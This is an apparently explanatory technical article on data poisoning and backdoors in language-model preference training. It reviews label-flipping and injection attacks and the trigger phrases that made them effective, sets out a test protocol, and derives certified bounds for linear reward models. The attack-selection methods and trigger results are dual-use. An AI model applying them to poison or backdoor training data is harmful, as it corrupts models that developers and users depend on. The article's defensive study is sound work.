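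They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and trained a policy on the result. It wrote a longer answer than the clean policy for 73.1% of prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments). As a control, they flipped the same number of labels at random among comparisons that the shorter response had won. This gave longer answers for only 57.1% of prompts, so most of the effect came from carefully selecting which labels to flip.

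The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, but the policy's rate of harmful answers rose by about a third, from 7.4% to 9.9%. So a small change in the reward model's accuracy didn't guarantee a small change in the policy's safety. In a backdoor version triggered by questions beginning with "How", answers were longer for 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of those without it.

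In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested injection instead, aiming to make a chatbot mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative way. They had a language model rewrite good responses to include the entity, then added comparisons in which the rewritten response won and others in which a response with the opposite sentiment lost. The injected comparisons made up 1% of a dataset taken from Reddit and 4.6% of one about helpfulness.

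The poisoned reward models preferred the rewritten response to the original good one 80% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. Their accuracy on clean comparisons didn't fall. A clean reward model trained on the Reddit data already preferred the rewritten responses 65% of the time, so poisoning added only about 25 points there. On the helpfulness data, poisoning raised the rate from 22% to 88%. The poisoned models' rates on the two datasets were almost the same, so a clean model is needed to see how much the poisoning changed each one.

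The next step was to train the chatbot by best-of-N, which in this case meant generating 32 responses to each prompt and training on the one with the highest reward. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, entity and sentiment met the study's criterion for success, which required the share of desired responses to keep rising and to reach at least 10%. Ten of the 12 positive attacks affected at least 95% of test prompts, but negative opinions were harder to induce. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model preferred the rewritten responses at least 82.8% of the time. These experiments also put rewritten responses into the data first used to train the chatbot to answer prompts, so the results don't isolate the reward model's contribution.

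### Model size and the poisoned share

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) examined whether using a larger model or showing that poison is rare might let a developer avoid these tests. They trained 22 models with DPO. One attack rewrote the winning response in 3% of a dataset's comparisons to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The other swapped the winner and loser in 5% of another dataset's comparisons to make answers worse on a chosen quality, such as helpfulness. Both used the trigger "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

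Vulnerability to the first attack varied widely across models and subjects. Averaged over the four subjects, the attack raised the share of triggered responses that mentioned the subject by 82 percentage points in one model and by less than one point in another. Within Llama-3-8b, the increase was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. The second attack was more consistent across models, and it reduced helpfulness and instruction-following much more than truthfulness or honesty.

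Larger models weren't reliably safer. The Qwen-2.5 family gives the clearest comparison because it includes six sizes.

| Qwen-2.5 model size (billions of parameters) | Increase in mentions, in points | Loss of answer quality, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 16 | 27 |
| 7 | 31 | 28 |
| 14 | 78 | 31 |
| 32 | 54 | 33 |

In this family, the damage to answer quality grew with every increase in model size. Mentions also tended to increase, though less steadily. But the larger of two Llama-2 models was far more resistant to the first attack, with an increase of 12 points compared with 67 for the smaller one. Developers can't predict a model's vulnerability from its size, so they need to test the model they intend to deploy.

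Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, their fitted curve is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the fraction of triggered responses that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share, written as a fraction. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies f by about 4.2. The formula gives 0.25% of responses at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

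They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. By their own formula, though, this attack's effect stays tiny at small budgets and then rises very steeply. This is arguably worse for a developer who tests only one budget, because a test at 1% would look reassuring, but the model would fail badly if the attacker controlled five times as much. The formula can't hold far beyond the tested range, because it gives more than 100% of responses once the poisoned share exceeds about 5.2%.

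The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the amount of poisoned data. With the same share of poison, the trigger "What do you think?" increased Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla by 6 points, while "SUDO" increased them by 97. Triggers can also work when the wording isn't exact. An earlier version of the study by Fu and colleagues tested six paraphrases of "What do you think?" in the attack on helpfulness. The original phrase reduced the same model's helpfulness by 48 points, and the paraphrases reduced it by 2 to 19. A developer searching for a backdoor might therefore see a weak version of its effect without finding the exact phrase.

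### Tests on newer models

Later work has mostly made the attacks more efficient. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that an attacker can often replace a set of label flips with a smaller one that has a similar effect. In a linear reward model, flips influence the trained reward only through the sum of their feature differences. In a large dataset, many sets of flips usually have the same sum, and some of them contain fewer flips.

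They applied this to RankPoison on three language models they trained with DPO. It reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on one dataset and by 20% to 30% on a larger one. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. With 30% fewer flips on the larger dataset, Phi-3.5-mini's answers became 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original attack. With 20% fewer flips, Llama-2-13b's answers still became 127% longer, compared with 163% for the original attack.

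Newer attacks also select poisoned data by its predicted effect. Yang and colleagues attack DPO by choosing which labels to flip based on the fixed change in gradient from each flip. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that process both images and text. The attack scores each candidate comparison by how much it should reduce a chosen margin after a small training step, then uses the K with the highest scores. *SAFER* (2025) instead uses interpretable features inside the reward model to decide which comparisons to alter.

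Sanderson and colleagues found that flipping 2% of the comparisons used for DPO was enough to make a backdoor work every time on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, released in 2025. Their attack on a separate reward model failed with 5% of its comparisons poisoned, whereas Wu and colleagues got 93% success with 1%. These results are compatible because Sanderson and colleagues chose comparisons at random and wanted the policy to answer harmful requests in general, while Wu and colleagues chose the most relevant labels and promoted one response. Testing only one training stage can also understate the risk, since attackers may poison several.

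None of these preference tests used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and many current models are much larger. The results on size were mixed, so they give little basis for predicting how the larger models would behave.

Two studies of fine-tuning on example answers suggest that the percentage of poisoned data can be a misleading measure of an attack's strength. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, for both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied a backdoor that made a model answer in German and found that, at a fixed dataset size, the effect first rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. With 100,000 clean examples, the attack on Qwen3-8B worked with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400, and with 100,000 poisoned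 examples and no clean ones, it worked at most 4% of the time. Nobody has shown that preference comparisons behave this way, but a developer shouldn't assume that more poisoned examples are always more dangerous.

### A test protocol

For the hypothetical dataset, a reasonable test might look like this.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Targets | 20 chosen in advance: 10 low-scoring responses to promote and 10 high-scoring responses to demote |
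| Budgets | 100, 300, 1,000 and 2,000 flipped labels, plus an unaltered dataset |
| Access | Any label in the dataset, or only the labels of randomly drawn annotators |
| Attacks | One gradient-based and one distance-based, with random flips as a control |
| Training | From the same starting model each time, with five random seeds per setting |
| Measures | Margins, winners, overall accuracy, accuracy near the target, and the policy's behavior |

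The developer should fix the targets before seeing any results, and choose them from topics where a changed preference would do real harm. Twenty targets are worth testing because the Trump and Tesla results differed even though they came from the same model with the same share of poison. If backdoors are a concern, the test should also use several triggers, including one that looks out of place in its prompt. Developers who accept outside text should also test injections, because flips can't represent them.

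The budgets should extend past K in case the estimate of K is too low. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) instead used the smallest budget at which an attack had some success, because differences between ways of choosing poison are easiest to see there. That approach suits a comparison between attacks. The results should give both the number of poisoned comparisons and their share.

Letting the attacker choose which labels to change simulates someone who can edit the stored file, and a bound for "any 1,000 labels" has to cover this case. Restricting the attacker to the labels of five random annotators simulates the original threat of bribery. If the first attack succeeds and the second fails, protecting the file is probably more urgent than recruiting more annotators.

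Each altered dataset needs a complete training run, because the gradient-based method predicts the effect of small changes and may not predict the combined effect of a thousand flips. Results also vary with the random seed. If the margin between two responses has a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, the difference in average margin between five clean runs and five poisoned ones has a standard error of about 0.13, so an apparent shift of 0.1 would be very weak evidence of an effect. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) follows good practice by reporting the average and spread over ten seeds for its attacks on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models.

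With twenty targets, four budgets, two attacks and five seeds, even this modest test requires 800 training runs for each kind of access, before any controls. A developer can reduce the compute needed by screening settings on a smaller model and repeating the most damaging ones on the real model. *Pick Your Poison* did some of its searches on a model with 360 million parameters, where each trial took about a minute. Vulnerability can increase or decrease with model size, so the smaller model is useful only for choosing what to test.

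The most direct measure is how far each target's margin moved, because a developer can compare it with a claimed bound. The largest shift is worth reporting as well as the average, since a bound has to cover the worst case. The developer should also count how many comparisons changed winner, using new responses similar to the target rather than those in the comparisons the attacker flipped. They should then train a policy on the worst few reward models and compare it with a policy trained on the unaltered data. That data might already contain poison, so the test measures only the additional harm.

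### Why surviving the test proves no bound

Suppose the reward model passes, and none of the attacks tried with 1,000 flips moves any target's margin by more than 0.2. The developer has tested only a few hundred sets of 1,000 labels, while the number of possible sets that size from 100,000 labels has more than 2,400 digits. The attacks use sensible methods to choose which labels to flip, but they are not guaranteed to find the most damaging set.

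Past results give good reason to expect better attacks. With 3% poison, the trigger "What do you think?" hardly affected how often Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla, but another trigger made the attack almost always succeed. A developer who tested only the first trigger would have underestimated the poison's effect. Similarly, RankPoison used a 5% budget to produce longer answers, but this was not the minimum, since Kusaka and colleagues later did it with up to 30% fewer flips.

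If a developer publishes the test and adjusts training until the model passes, an attacker can search for poison that works against the adjusted training. The developer can report that two named attacks, with up to 1,000 flips and 20 listed targets, moved no margin by more than 0.2, but would need a proof to say the same of every attack with 1,000 flips.

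## Calculating a worst-case bound for a linear reward

For a linear reward model, a proof that covers every set of flips takes only a few lines. The developer can get the features by running each prompt and response through an existing language model and recording its internal activations, then train only the weights that turn those features into a reward.

Let θ be the vector of weights and v a comparison's feature difference, the winner's features minus the loser's. The reward margin is θ · v, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training looks for the θ that minimizes

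average of log(1 + e^(−θ·v)) + (λ/2) × |θ|².

The average is over all N comparisons, and |θ| is the length of θ. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Developers often add a penalty like this to keep a model from fitting noise, but here the proof depends on it.

### From K flips to a limit on the weights

Flipping a label shifts its comparison's gradient by v. The gradient is −(1 − p)v before the flip and pv after it, where p is the probability that the model gives the original label. The difference does not depend on p, so the shift is the same throughout training. For DPO with a log-linear policy, the equivalent of a linear reward, Yang and colleagues prove that the shift is βv.

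An attacker who flips K of N labels shifts the gradient of the average loss by the sum of K feature differences, divided by N. If every response's feature vector has length at most 1, each difference has length at most 2, so the total shift is at most 2K/N. For 1,000 flips among 100,000 comparisons, this bound is 0.02.

The penalty turns this into a limit on the weights. It makes the training objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction at least as much as (λ/2) × |θ|² does. With a single weight, the slope of the objective would rise by at least λ for every unit the weight increased. So if λ is 0.1 and the slope at some point is 0.02, the minimum, where the slope is zero, is at most 0.2 away. With many weights, if the gradient at some point has length g, the minimum is likewise at most g/λ away.

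Before the attack, the gradient is zero at the trained weights. After K flips, the gradient at those same weights has length at most 2K/N. The new minimum is therefore at most

2K / (Nλ)

from the old one.

In the hypothetical dataset, 1,000 flips can move the weights by at most 0.2 if λ is 0.1. As before, no reward margin can then move by more than twice that distance, or 0.4. The margin limit of 0.6 in the earlier examples corresponds to a λ of about 0.067.

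If λ is 0.001, the bound lets the weights move by up to 20, which is too loose to be useful. At the minimum, λ|θ|² equals the average of m / (1 + e^m) over the comparisons, where m is each comparison's margin. That average never exceeds 0.279, so the weights can't be longer than 16.7, whatever the labels are. A margin is then at most 16.7 times the length of its feature difference, but the bound lets it move by 20 times that length, so the bound can't show that any response wins. With 1,000 flips among 100,000 comparisons, the same is true for every λ below about 0.0014.

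Replacing whole comparisons doubles the bound to 4K/(Nλ), or 0.4 when λ is 0.1. Each replacement removes one contribution to the gradient and adds another, possibly in the opposite direction, and each contribution can have length up to 2. Injection is less damaging because all the honest comparisons remain. Adding 1,000 comparisons to the original 100,000 moves the weights by at most about 0.22.

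### Using only the observed data

The developer has only the observed dataset, which may already contain false labels. They can still calculate the bound without knowing which labels are false. If the attacker flipped at most K labels, flipping the same ones back would restore the clean dataset, so the clean dataset is within K flips of the observed one. The weights it would have produced are therefore within 2K/(Nλ) of the weights the developer has.

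Measuring the feature differences can tighten the bound. Yang and colleagues point out in their work on robust DPO that flipping a label reverses the direction of a feature difference but not its length. The developer can therefore measure the lengths in the observed data and replace 2K with the sum of the K largest. If the 1,000 longest differences average 1.2, the limit at λ = 0.1 falls from 0.2 to 0.12. In one dataset of 160,000 comparisons, 35,256 had a feature difference of zero, so flipping their labels would have no effect on a linear reward.

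This helps less against replacement. The developer can measure the lengths of the comparisons in the observed dataset, but not of the honest ones the attacker removed, so they must still allow a length of 2 for each removed comparison.

Adding up lengths also assumes that all K differences point the same way. Yang and colleagues use another limit on the length of the sum to count the flips an attacker needs to reach a chosen target. Their limit is √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of feature differences, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. If 100,000 differences of length 1 were spread evenly over 384 features, the spectral norm would be about 16. The sum of any 1,000 of them would then have a length of at most about 510, roughly half the bound of 1,000 from adding up lengths. Real features are probably less evenly spread, which would make the improvement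 smaller, but the developer can calculate it for their own data.

### Certifying one comparison from its margin

Suppose the reward model prefers response A to response B, and the developer wants to know whether it would have done so if trained on the clean labels. They need two numbers: the observed margin and the length of the feature difference between A and B. The answer is yes if

observed margin > length of feature difference × 2K / (Nλ).

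The table applies this to three comparisons with K = 1,000 and λ = 0.1. The last column gives the largest number of flips for which the proof still works.

| Observed margin | Length of feature difference | Most the margin can move | A certainly wins? | Largest K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.16 | Yes | 1,874 |
| 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.36 | Not proven | 833 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 | Yes | 1,249 |

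The pair with the smallest margin is certified, while a pair with a margin six times as large isn't. The two responses in the last row have nearly the same features, so any change in the weights affects both rewards almost equally. A developer who certified only the pairs with the largest margins would miss cases like this.

A and B don't have to be in the training data. The developer can check any number of comparisons without weakening the guarantee, because a single limit on the weights covers them all. But the certificate means only that the clean labels would have led to the same choice, not that people prefer A. A comparison without a certificate may still be safe.

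### What a strong penalty costs

Raising λ makes the bound smaller, but it also shrinks the preferences learned from honest labels. Suppose every feature difference has length 1 and 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern whether an answer cites a source. Citing a source has its own feature, which doesn't affect any other comparison. People prefer the answer with a citation in 7,300 of the 10,000, so without a penalty its margin would be 0.99. The table shows what happens when an attacker flips 1,000 of those 7,300 labels.

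| λ | Margin before attack | Margin after attack | Actual movement | Bound on movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 10.00 |

The answer with the citation scores higher in every row, but the bound guarantees this only when λ is at least 0.02. At λ = 0.1 the bound is close to the true value, but the penalty has reduced the preference by more than four fifths. The penalty barely reduces the preference at λ = 0.001, but the bound is then 23 times too large.

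The bound becomes so loose because it ignores the honest labels, which also limit how far the attack can move the reward. In this example, they add about 0.02 to the curvature in the direction of the citation feature. Including that would reduce the last bound from 10 to about 0.47. Yang and colleagues include this curvature in their bounds for robust DPO, but they must assume that training stays within a limited region, since the logistic loss flattens out as margins grow. A general bound also has to use the direction with the least curvature. A quality that appears in only 100 comparisons would add about 0.0002, which would barely tighten the bound.

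Multiplying every reward by five would restore the citation margin at λ = 0.1, but it would also multiply the bound by five. It wouldn't correct the balance between preferences, because the penalty shrinks preferences tested in fewer comparisons more. Suppose response A has a quality that people prefer in 73% of 1,000 comparisons, and response B has another that they prefer in 55% of 10,000. Without a penalty, A's advantage of 0.99 outweighs B's of 0.20. With λ at 0.1, these shrink to 0.02 and 0.04, so B gets the higher reward even without an attack.

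Yang and colleagues trained policies with DPO on fixed features, using 6,000 comparisons from each of three public preference datasets and a λ of 0.001. They then measured each policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels without a penalty. Lower divergence is better.

| Dataset | 5% flipped, no penalty | 5% flipped, penalty | 30% flipped, no penalty | 30% flipped, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
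| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.043 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

The penalty helped a lot against the 30% attack, but with 5% of labels flipped it did more harm than the attack. In a larger experiment with 160,000 comparisons, the penalty alone moved the policy by 0.069, while randomly flipping 30% of the labels moved it by 0.041. Yet a λ of 0.001 is too weak to prove anything about the hypothetical dataset, even when the attacker controls only 1% of the labels. The 5% attack fell further short of its target than the larger attacks did, so the penalty might look more worthwhile against a better attack.

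The stability bound doesn't include the penalty's own effect on the model, since it compares two models trained with the same penalty. To bound the distance to an unpenalized model trained on clean data, Yang and colleagues have to add up to λR to the gradient shift, where R is the radius of the region that training stays within. As λ grows, their bound approaches R, so it adds little to the fact that training stayed in the region.

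### Checking the assumptions

The proof requires fixed features, so the comparisons can't influence the network that produces the features. The choice of λ also can't depend on the labels. If the developer tries several values and keeps the one that predicts the labels best, an attacker might change which value is chosen, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Standardizing the features with dataset averages is safe against flips, because they don't change the texts, but not against replacement or injection.

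The limit on a margin grows with the square of the maximum feature length. If the feature vectors had length up to 10 instead of 1, each flip could shift the gradient ten times as far, and each margin would be ten times as sensitive to the weights, so the limit would rise from 0.4 to 40. The developer can avoid this by shrinking any vector longer than 1 to length 1, both in training and when the model is in use.

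The meaning of λ also depends on the software. The formula here uses the average loss, but some programs use the sum, as do Yang and colleagues in their work on attacks. With 100,000 comparisons, a λ of 0.1 for the average is equivalent to 10,000 for the sum. A developer who entered 0.1 in a program that uses the sum would have almost no penalty.

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum, but strong convexity limits the error. If training stops when the gradient has length 0.001, the weights are within 0.001/λ of the minimum. That adds 0.01 to the limit on how far the weights can shift when λ is 0.1, and 1 when λ is 0.001. If the clean model used for comparison would also have stopped early, the limit needs to include this amount twice.

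The bound also requires K to be correct. With nine malicious annotators instead of five, the first comparison in the certification table would barely keep its certificate, because its margin of 0.30 could move by 0.29. The third would lose its certificate, because its margin of 0.05 could move by 0.07.

### Why the proof fails for a deep reward model

The proof doesn't apply to most reward models, which are language models in which training adjusts the whole network. Flipping a label still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, which Yang and colleagues calculate as the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. Those gradients are just the features in a linear model, but in a deep model they change as the parameters change, so a list compiled before training may no longer identify the most damaging flips by the end.

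The training objective of a deep network also isn't strongly convex in general. It can have several separate minima, and a small shift in the gradient may change which one training reaches. The distance between two minima doesn't depend on K, so a few flips could move the parameters a long way. An ordinary weight penalty is usually too weak to merge the minima into one.

The bound compares two sets of weights applied to the same features, so applying it to a network's last layer alone omits the effect of the poisoned labels on the features themselves. The reward is a weighted sum of that layer's input features, but the network learned those features from the poisoned labels, and training on clean labels would have changed them.

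A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the network and training only the last layer. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on simple tasks, as in the product-review tests by Wu and colleagues. The guarantee will cover only the last stage of training unless the frozen network was trained on data that the attacker couldn't influence.

### Bounds for neural networks

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds a neural network by tracking the possible values of every parameter through training. Each parameter starts from a single known value. At every step, the method calculates the range of gradients that could result from the possible parameter values and up to K altered examples. It uses this range to update an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached. After training, the developer checks whether any combination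 of values inside the intervals would change the model's output.

If an attacker can replace examples, a crafted example could produce an arbitrarily large gradient, so training has to clip each entry of every example's gradient to a fixed range. The guarantee applies only to a model trained this way. The order of the data, the starting parameters and the training settings must also stay the same. The bound for a linear reward doesn't depend on the order of the data or the starting parameters, because its objective has only one minimum.

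The calculation typically adds less than twice the normal training time, but the intervals can be much too wide. The method finds the worst K changes for each parameter separately, although no single attack is likely to be the worst for all of them. It also assumes that the attacker can alter K examples in every batch. The intervals never narrow, because each training step widens them by the learning rate times the width of the range of gradients. If each step adds 10%, an interval becomes 117 times as wide after 50 steps, even if the real training runs are getting closer together. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data.

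*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) assesses these bounds more harshly, saying that they stop ruling anything out within a few training iterations, especially when a model chooses among many classes, and that they had been tested only on small networks. Preference comparisons have only two possible outcomes, which should help a little, but reward models can have billions of parameters. The paper's own exact certificates apply to extremely wide networks, which behave like linear models with fixed features.

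Another approach can remove the looseness. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. A solver then searches for the most damaging attack and for a proof that no other attack does more harm. If it runs out of time, it still gives a valid limit, though not an exact one.

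So far, the exact method works only on very small problems. The tests used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. With 100 examples and an hour of computing, the solver could prove the worst case for at most five label flips. Earlier methods that track ranges of parameters certified 0% accuracy in all of these tests, partly because each example matters more in a small dataset. The exact method also needs a loss function that the solver can represent exactly, which excludes the logistic loss used with the Bradley-Terry model. For a linear reward, bounding the effect of 1,000 flips among 100,000 comparisons requires little more than sorting the feature differences by length.

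## Working out whether an attacker can force a chosen result

The bounds for a linear reward limit how far an attacker can move the weights, but an attacker who wants a particular result also has to move them in the right direction. An attacker who can add any number of comparisons they wrote themselves can force any result that a linear reward can represent, but one who can only flip labels can't reach some results, however many they flip.

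### Forcing a policy with added comparisons

Nika and colleagues study the smallest number of comparisons a fully informed attacker must add to an existing dataset to force a policy close to a chosen target. The developer trains either a linear reward or, with DPO, a log-linear policy, with a weight penalty in both cases. They assume the attacker can produce any feature difference, which is generous because a real attacker would have to find text with almost exactly the right features.

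Training stops where the gradient is zero. At the attacker's target weights ω, the existing comparisons and the penalty produce some gradient G, which the added comparisons have to cancel. They can all be copies of one comparison whose feature difference lies along G. If the copy has margin m at the target weights, multiplying its gradient by ω gives a pull of size m / (1 + e^m). This peaks at about 0.278, when m is about 1.28. At larger margins the model already agrees with the comparison, so it pulls less. The attack therefore takes

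|ω · G| / 0.278

comparisons, rounded up.

Nika and colleagues turn this into general limits. In the table, n is the number of existing comparisons, λ is the penalty on the summed loss, and L is the length of the target weights.

| Training method | Added comparisons that are always enough |
|---|---|
| Reward model, policy picks the top-scoring response | (2n + λ)(a² + aC) / 0.278 |
| Reward model, policy has a KL penalty | (2nL + λL²) / 0.278 |
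| DPO, almost exact target | (nβ + λ) × d × (3L + S) / 0.278 |

C is the length of the weights learned from the existing data. The quantity a grows with the margin by which the target responses must win, the number of prompts and responses, and the similarity between the features of competing responses. For DPO, S is the length of the starting policy's weights, and d is the distance from the target to the weights that the existing data would produce.

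All three limits grow roughly in proportion to the size of the original dataset. For the hypothetical dataset, with λ = 10,000 on the summed loss and target weights of length 1, the second formula gives about 754,000 added comparisons, more than seven times the size of the original dataset.

An attack with 754,000 comparisons always succeeds, but fewer may be enough, so this number doesn't guarantee protection against smaller attacks. Yang and colleagues describe the result as showing that the number of comparisons an attacker needs grows linearly with the dataset, but the result is an upper bound, so it can't show how many are needed.

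Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO. If D is the distance between the target weights and the starting policy's, less an allowance for tolerance, the attacker needs at least about

λD² / 0.278 − n

comparisons. The bound subtracts n because it treats every existing comparison as if it already helped the attacker as much as possible. For the hypothetical dataset it is negative unless D exceeds 1.67, so it rules out nothing closer. Nika and colleagues also use it to argue that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to reward learning, as the target moves away from the starting policy. That argument has force only when the dataset is small or the target is distant.

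A better lower bound comes from work on logistic regression, which uses the same loss as a linear reward model. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that injected data can't produce a given set of weights ω unless it amounts to at least

ω · g / 0.278

of the existing data, where g is the average gradient of that data at ω. The constant is the same because the maximum pull of a comparison is the same. So when ω · g is positive, the cost of forcing one exact set of weights really does grow in proportion to the honest data. When it is negative, any positive fraction will do, provided the attacker can make feature differences as long as they like.

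### What the length of a feature difference changes

In the earlier citation example, people prefer the answer with a citation in 7,300 of 10,000 comparisons, which gives citations a weight of 0.99 when the model is fitted without a penalty. The table shows how much poisoning it takes to push that weight just below zero, so that the answer without a citation scores higher, and to push it to −0.5.

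| Attack | Just below zero | To −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, feature difference of length 1 | 2,301 | 3,525 |
| Injections of length 1 | 4,601 | 9,336 |
| Injections of length 2 | 2,301 | 6,553 |
| Injections of any length | 1 | 6,329 |

For the −0.5 target, the general formula with no penalty would give at least 359,000 injections, over 50 times what the attacker needs. The formula is loose because it assumes all 100,000 comparisons counteract the attack at full strength, when only the 10,000 about citations counteract it at all.

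The single injection in the last row would need a feature difference longer than 4,600. If a developer shrinks every feature vector to length 1 or less, differences can be no longer than 2, and the attacker needs 2,301 comparisons instead of one to reverse the preference.

Without a limit on the number of comparisons, though, honest data only increases how many the attacker needs, because they can keep adding comparisons until they cancel any gradient. Fixing the texts in advance doesn't prevent this if people can vote on them without limit. Votes for and against the same response pull the weights in opposite directions, so enough votes on enough different pairs can push the weights almost anywhere. A developer who accepts unlimited outside comparisons therefore has no worst-case bound on the attacker's influence, however large the honest dataset is.

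### Which results label flips can reach

Flipping a preference label adds the same vector to the gradient whatever the current weights are, so Yang and colleagues can treat a flipping attack as a problem of adding vectors. They calculate the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target weights. The attack reaches the target if and only if some set of flip vectors adds up to the negative of that gradient. Since the attacker can use each flip only once, n comparisons give at most 2ⁿ possible sums, so the attacker can force at most 2ⁿ results.

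Suppose a linear reward has two features, brevity and politeness, and is trained on three comparisons with a λ of 1 on the summed loss. The winner is one unit briefer in the first comparison, one unit politer in the second, and both in the third, so the flip vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Training on the clean labels gives each feature a weight of 0.59.

An attacker who wants weights of (−0.69, 0.11) needs flips that add up to (2, 1). Flipping the first and third labels gives this sum, so the attacker can reach the target.

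Another attacker wants (−0.22, 1.42), which makes brevity slightly bad and politeness much more valuable. This requires flip vectors that sum to (1, −1), but none has a negative second entry. Every label that involves politeness already favors it, so flips can only weaken that preference. The attacker can't reach this target even by flipping every label.

A target that needs (0.5, 0.5) is also unreachable, but only because the attacker can't flip half a label. This obstacle gives little protection in a large dataset, where there are so many possible sums that one will often be very close to the required vector. Yang and colleagues allow for near misses. If the sum is within ε of the required vector, the trained weights are within ε/λ of the target.

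### How many flips a target needs

If every feature vector has length at most 1, a flip vector has length at most 2β under DPO. Yang and colleagues therefore prove that an exact attack needs at least

(length of the target gradient) / 2β

flips. If the attacker accepts a miss of ε, the developer subtracts ε from the length before dividing. For a linear reward, the divisor is 2.

In the two-feature example, the reachable target has a gradient of length 2.24, so the bound is 1.12 flips. An attacker can't flip part of a label, so they need at least two flips, and two are enough. For the unreachable target, the bound is 0.71, which rounds up to one flip. No attack can reach this target, but a developer who calculated only the bound would think it was easy to reach.

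Deciding exactly whether a target is reachable is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the dataset. Even with one feature, the attacker has to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is a standard hard problem called subset sum. This hardness gives a developer little protection, because particular cases can be easy and an attacker may accept a result close to the target.

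A developer can avoid the hard search by solving an easier problem. Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker change each label's probability instead of flipping the label outright, which amounts to allowing fractions of a flip. Finding the smallest attack then becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Since whole flips are a special case of fractional ones, the answer is a lower bound on the number of whole flips the attacker needs. If the program has no solution, the attacker cannot reach the target.

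Kusaka and colleagues prove that, for reward models with fixed features, using more features never reduces the number of flips needed to reach the same target reward, because the attacker has more totals to match. In experiments on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, they couldn't remove any flips from an existing attack when the models had more features than there were training comparisons.

### Searching for an actual attack

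A lower bound may be well below the number of flips an attacker needs, so Yang and colleagues also give two algorithms that search for specific sets of flips that force the chosen result.

The first algorithm uses a lattice, the grid of points made by adding whole-number multiples of the flip vectors. Fast methods can approximate the lattice point nearest to a target, but that point might use the same flip three times, or a negative number of times. The algorithm therefore penalizes large multiples. If the penalty is large enough and negative multiples are excluded, the best solution uses each flip at most once. The penalty must also be small enough that the best solution among valid sets of flips is the exact attack with the fewest flips. These requirements can conflict, and Yang and colleagues prove that no single penalty works for every dataset. Both guarantees also apply only to the best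 solution, but the algorithm finds an approximate one, whose worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of labels.

The second algorithm is a greedy form of matching pursuit. It flips the label whose vector lines up best with what remains of the target, subtracts that vector, and repeats until it runs out of flips or gets close enough. Its guarantee depends on coherence, which measures how nearly parallel the two most similar flip vectors are, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. If all the vectors have the same length and an exact attack with K flips exists, the algorithm finds it whenever coherence is below 1 / (2K − 1), which is about 0.053 for ten flips.

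Real preference data is far from meeting this condition. Yang and colleagues used a frozen language model to compute features for comparisons in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A random subset of 401 comparisons had a coherence of 0.807, so the guarantee covered only one flip. They also selected 401 comparisons to be less alike, which reduced coherence to 0.263 and extended the guarantee to two flips. With ten flips to find, the greedy algorithm did noticeably better on the second subset, even though the guarantee didn't apply to either.

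The lattice algorithm was too slow for subsets of that size, so they tested it on 50 comparisons with seven flips. It found nearly all the right labels when the penalty was small, but missed many once the penalty grew. On one such case, both algorithms found all seven flips, the lattice algorithm in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one in about 0.0001 seconds.

Retraining on those seven flips moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean policy, measured by total difference in probabilities. Yang and colleagues compare this with a distance of about 0.012 between attacked policies and their targets. But the distance to the target changed little even when the lattice algorithm chose the wrong labels, so it is weak evidence that the attacks were precise.

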